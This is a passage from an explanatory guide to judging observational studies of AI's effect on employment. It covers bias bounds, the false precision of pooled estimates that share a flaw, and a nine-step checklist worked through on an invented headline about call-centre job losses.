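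Studies that disagree can also help bound the effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer junior staff at adopters, while Kharazian and colleagues found more. If hiring freezes bias the first estimate downwards, funding rounds bias the second upwards, and AI has the same effect on both kinds of firm, then that effect lies between the two estimates, −9% and +12%. The last condition is doubtful because the two studies cover such different firms.

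Agreement among studies is weak evidence when they share a flaw. Suppose ten studies identify adopters from press releases, and each has the thousand firms' bias and a standard error of 3 points. A single study would give an estimate of −5.4 with a range of about −11 to +0.5, which includes the true effect of −1. Pooling the ten narrows the range to between −7.3 and −3.5, which excludes it. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, cautions that confounding may persist after adjustment and that readers of pooled estimates should allow for it.

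### A checklist for a published claim

An invented headline, "AI wipes out 12,000 call-centre jobs", is based on a study of 200 firms that announced chatbots in 2025. The firms employed 100,000 call-centre staff and cut 12% of them within a year, while other firms cut 4% of theirs.

1. What would the adopters have done without AI? The headline assumes they would have cut nobody. If they would have cut 4% like the others, the excess is 8 points, or 8,000 jobs.
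2. Who counts as an adopter, and from when? Announcements include firms that never switched the chatbot on and omit firms that use one quietly. They may also attract firms that wanted a respectable reason for cuts.
3. What did the adopters want before AI? The study has no evidence on this. Budgets from 2022 would help, but a plan that a firm made because it expected chatbots is part of AI's effect.
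4. Is the comparison fair? The other firms should be in the same industries, with similar earlier trends, and should not be losing customers to the adopters.
5. Whom does the estimate describe? It covers firms that announce chatbots, which are probably larger than average.
6. Did anything change that chatbots could not affect? The same firms also cut their security guards by 5 points more than other firms did. If cost-cutting plans hit guards and call-centre staff equally, 3 points remain, or 3,000 jobs.
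7. How precise is the result? If the range around the 8 points runs from 2 to 14, the range around the remaining 3 is probably wider still and may well include zero.
8. Do studies with different biases agree? Another count of announcements would add little. A staggered rollout in random order would add much more.
9. How strong would a hidden motive have to be? Plans to cut a fifth of call-centre staff would explain all 8 points if they were 40 points more common among the adopters. A reader who finds that believable should not conclude from this study that chatbots eliminated any jobs.
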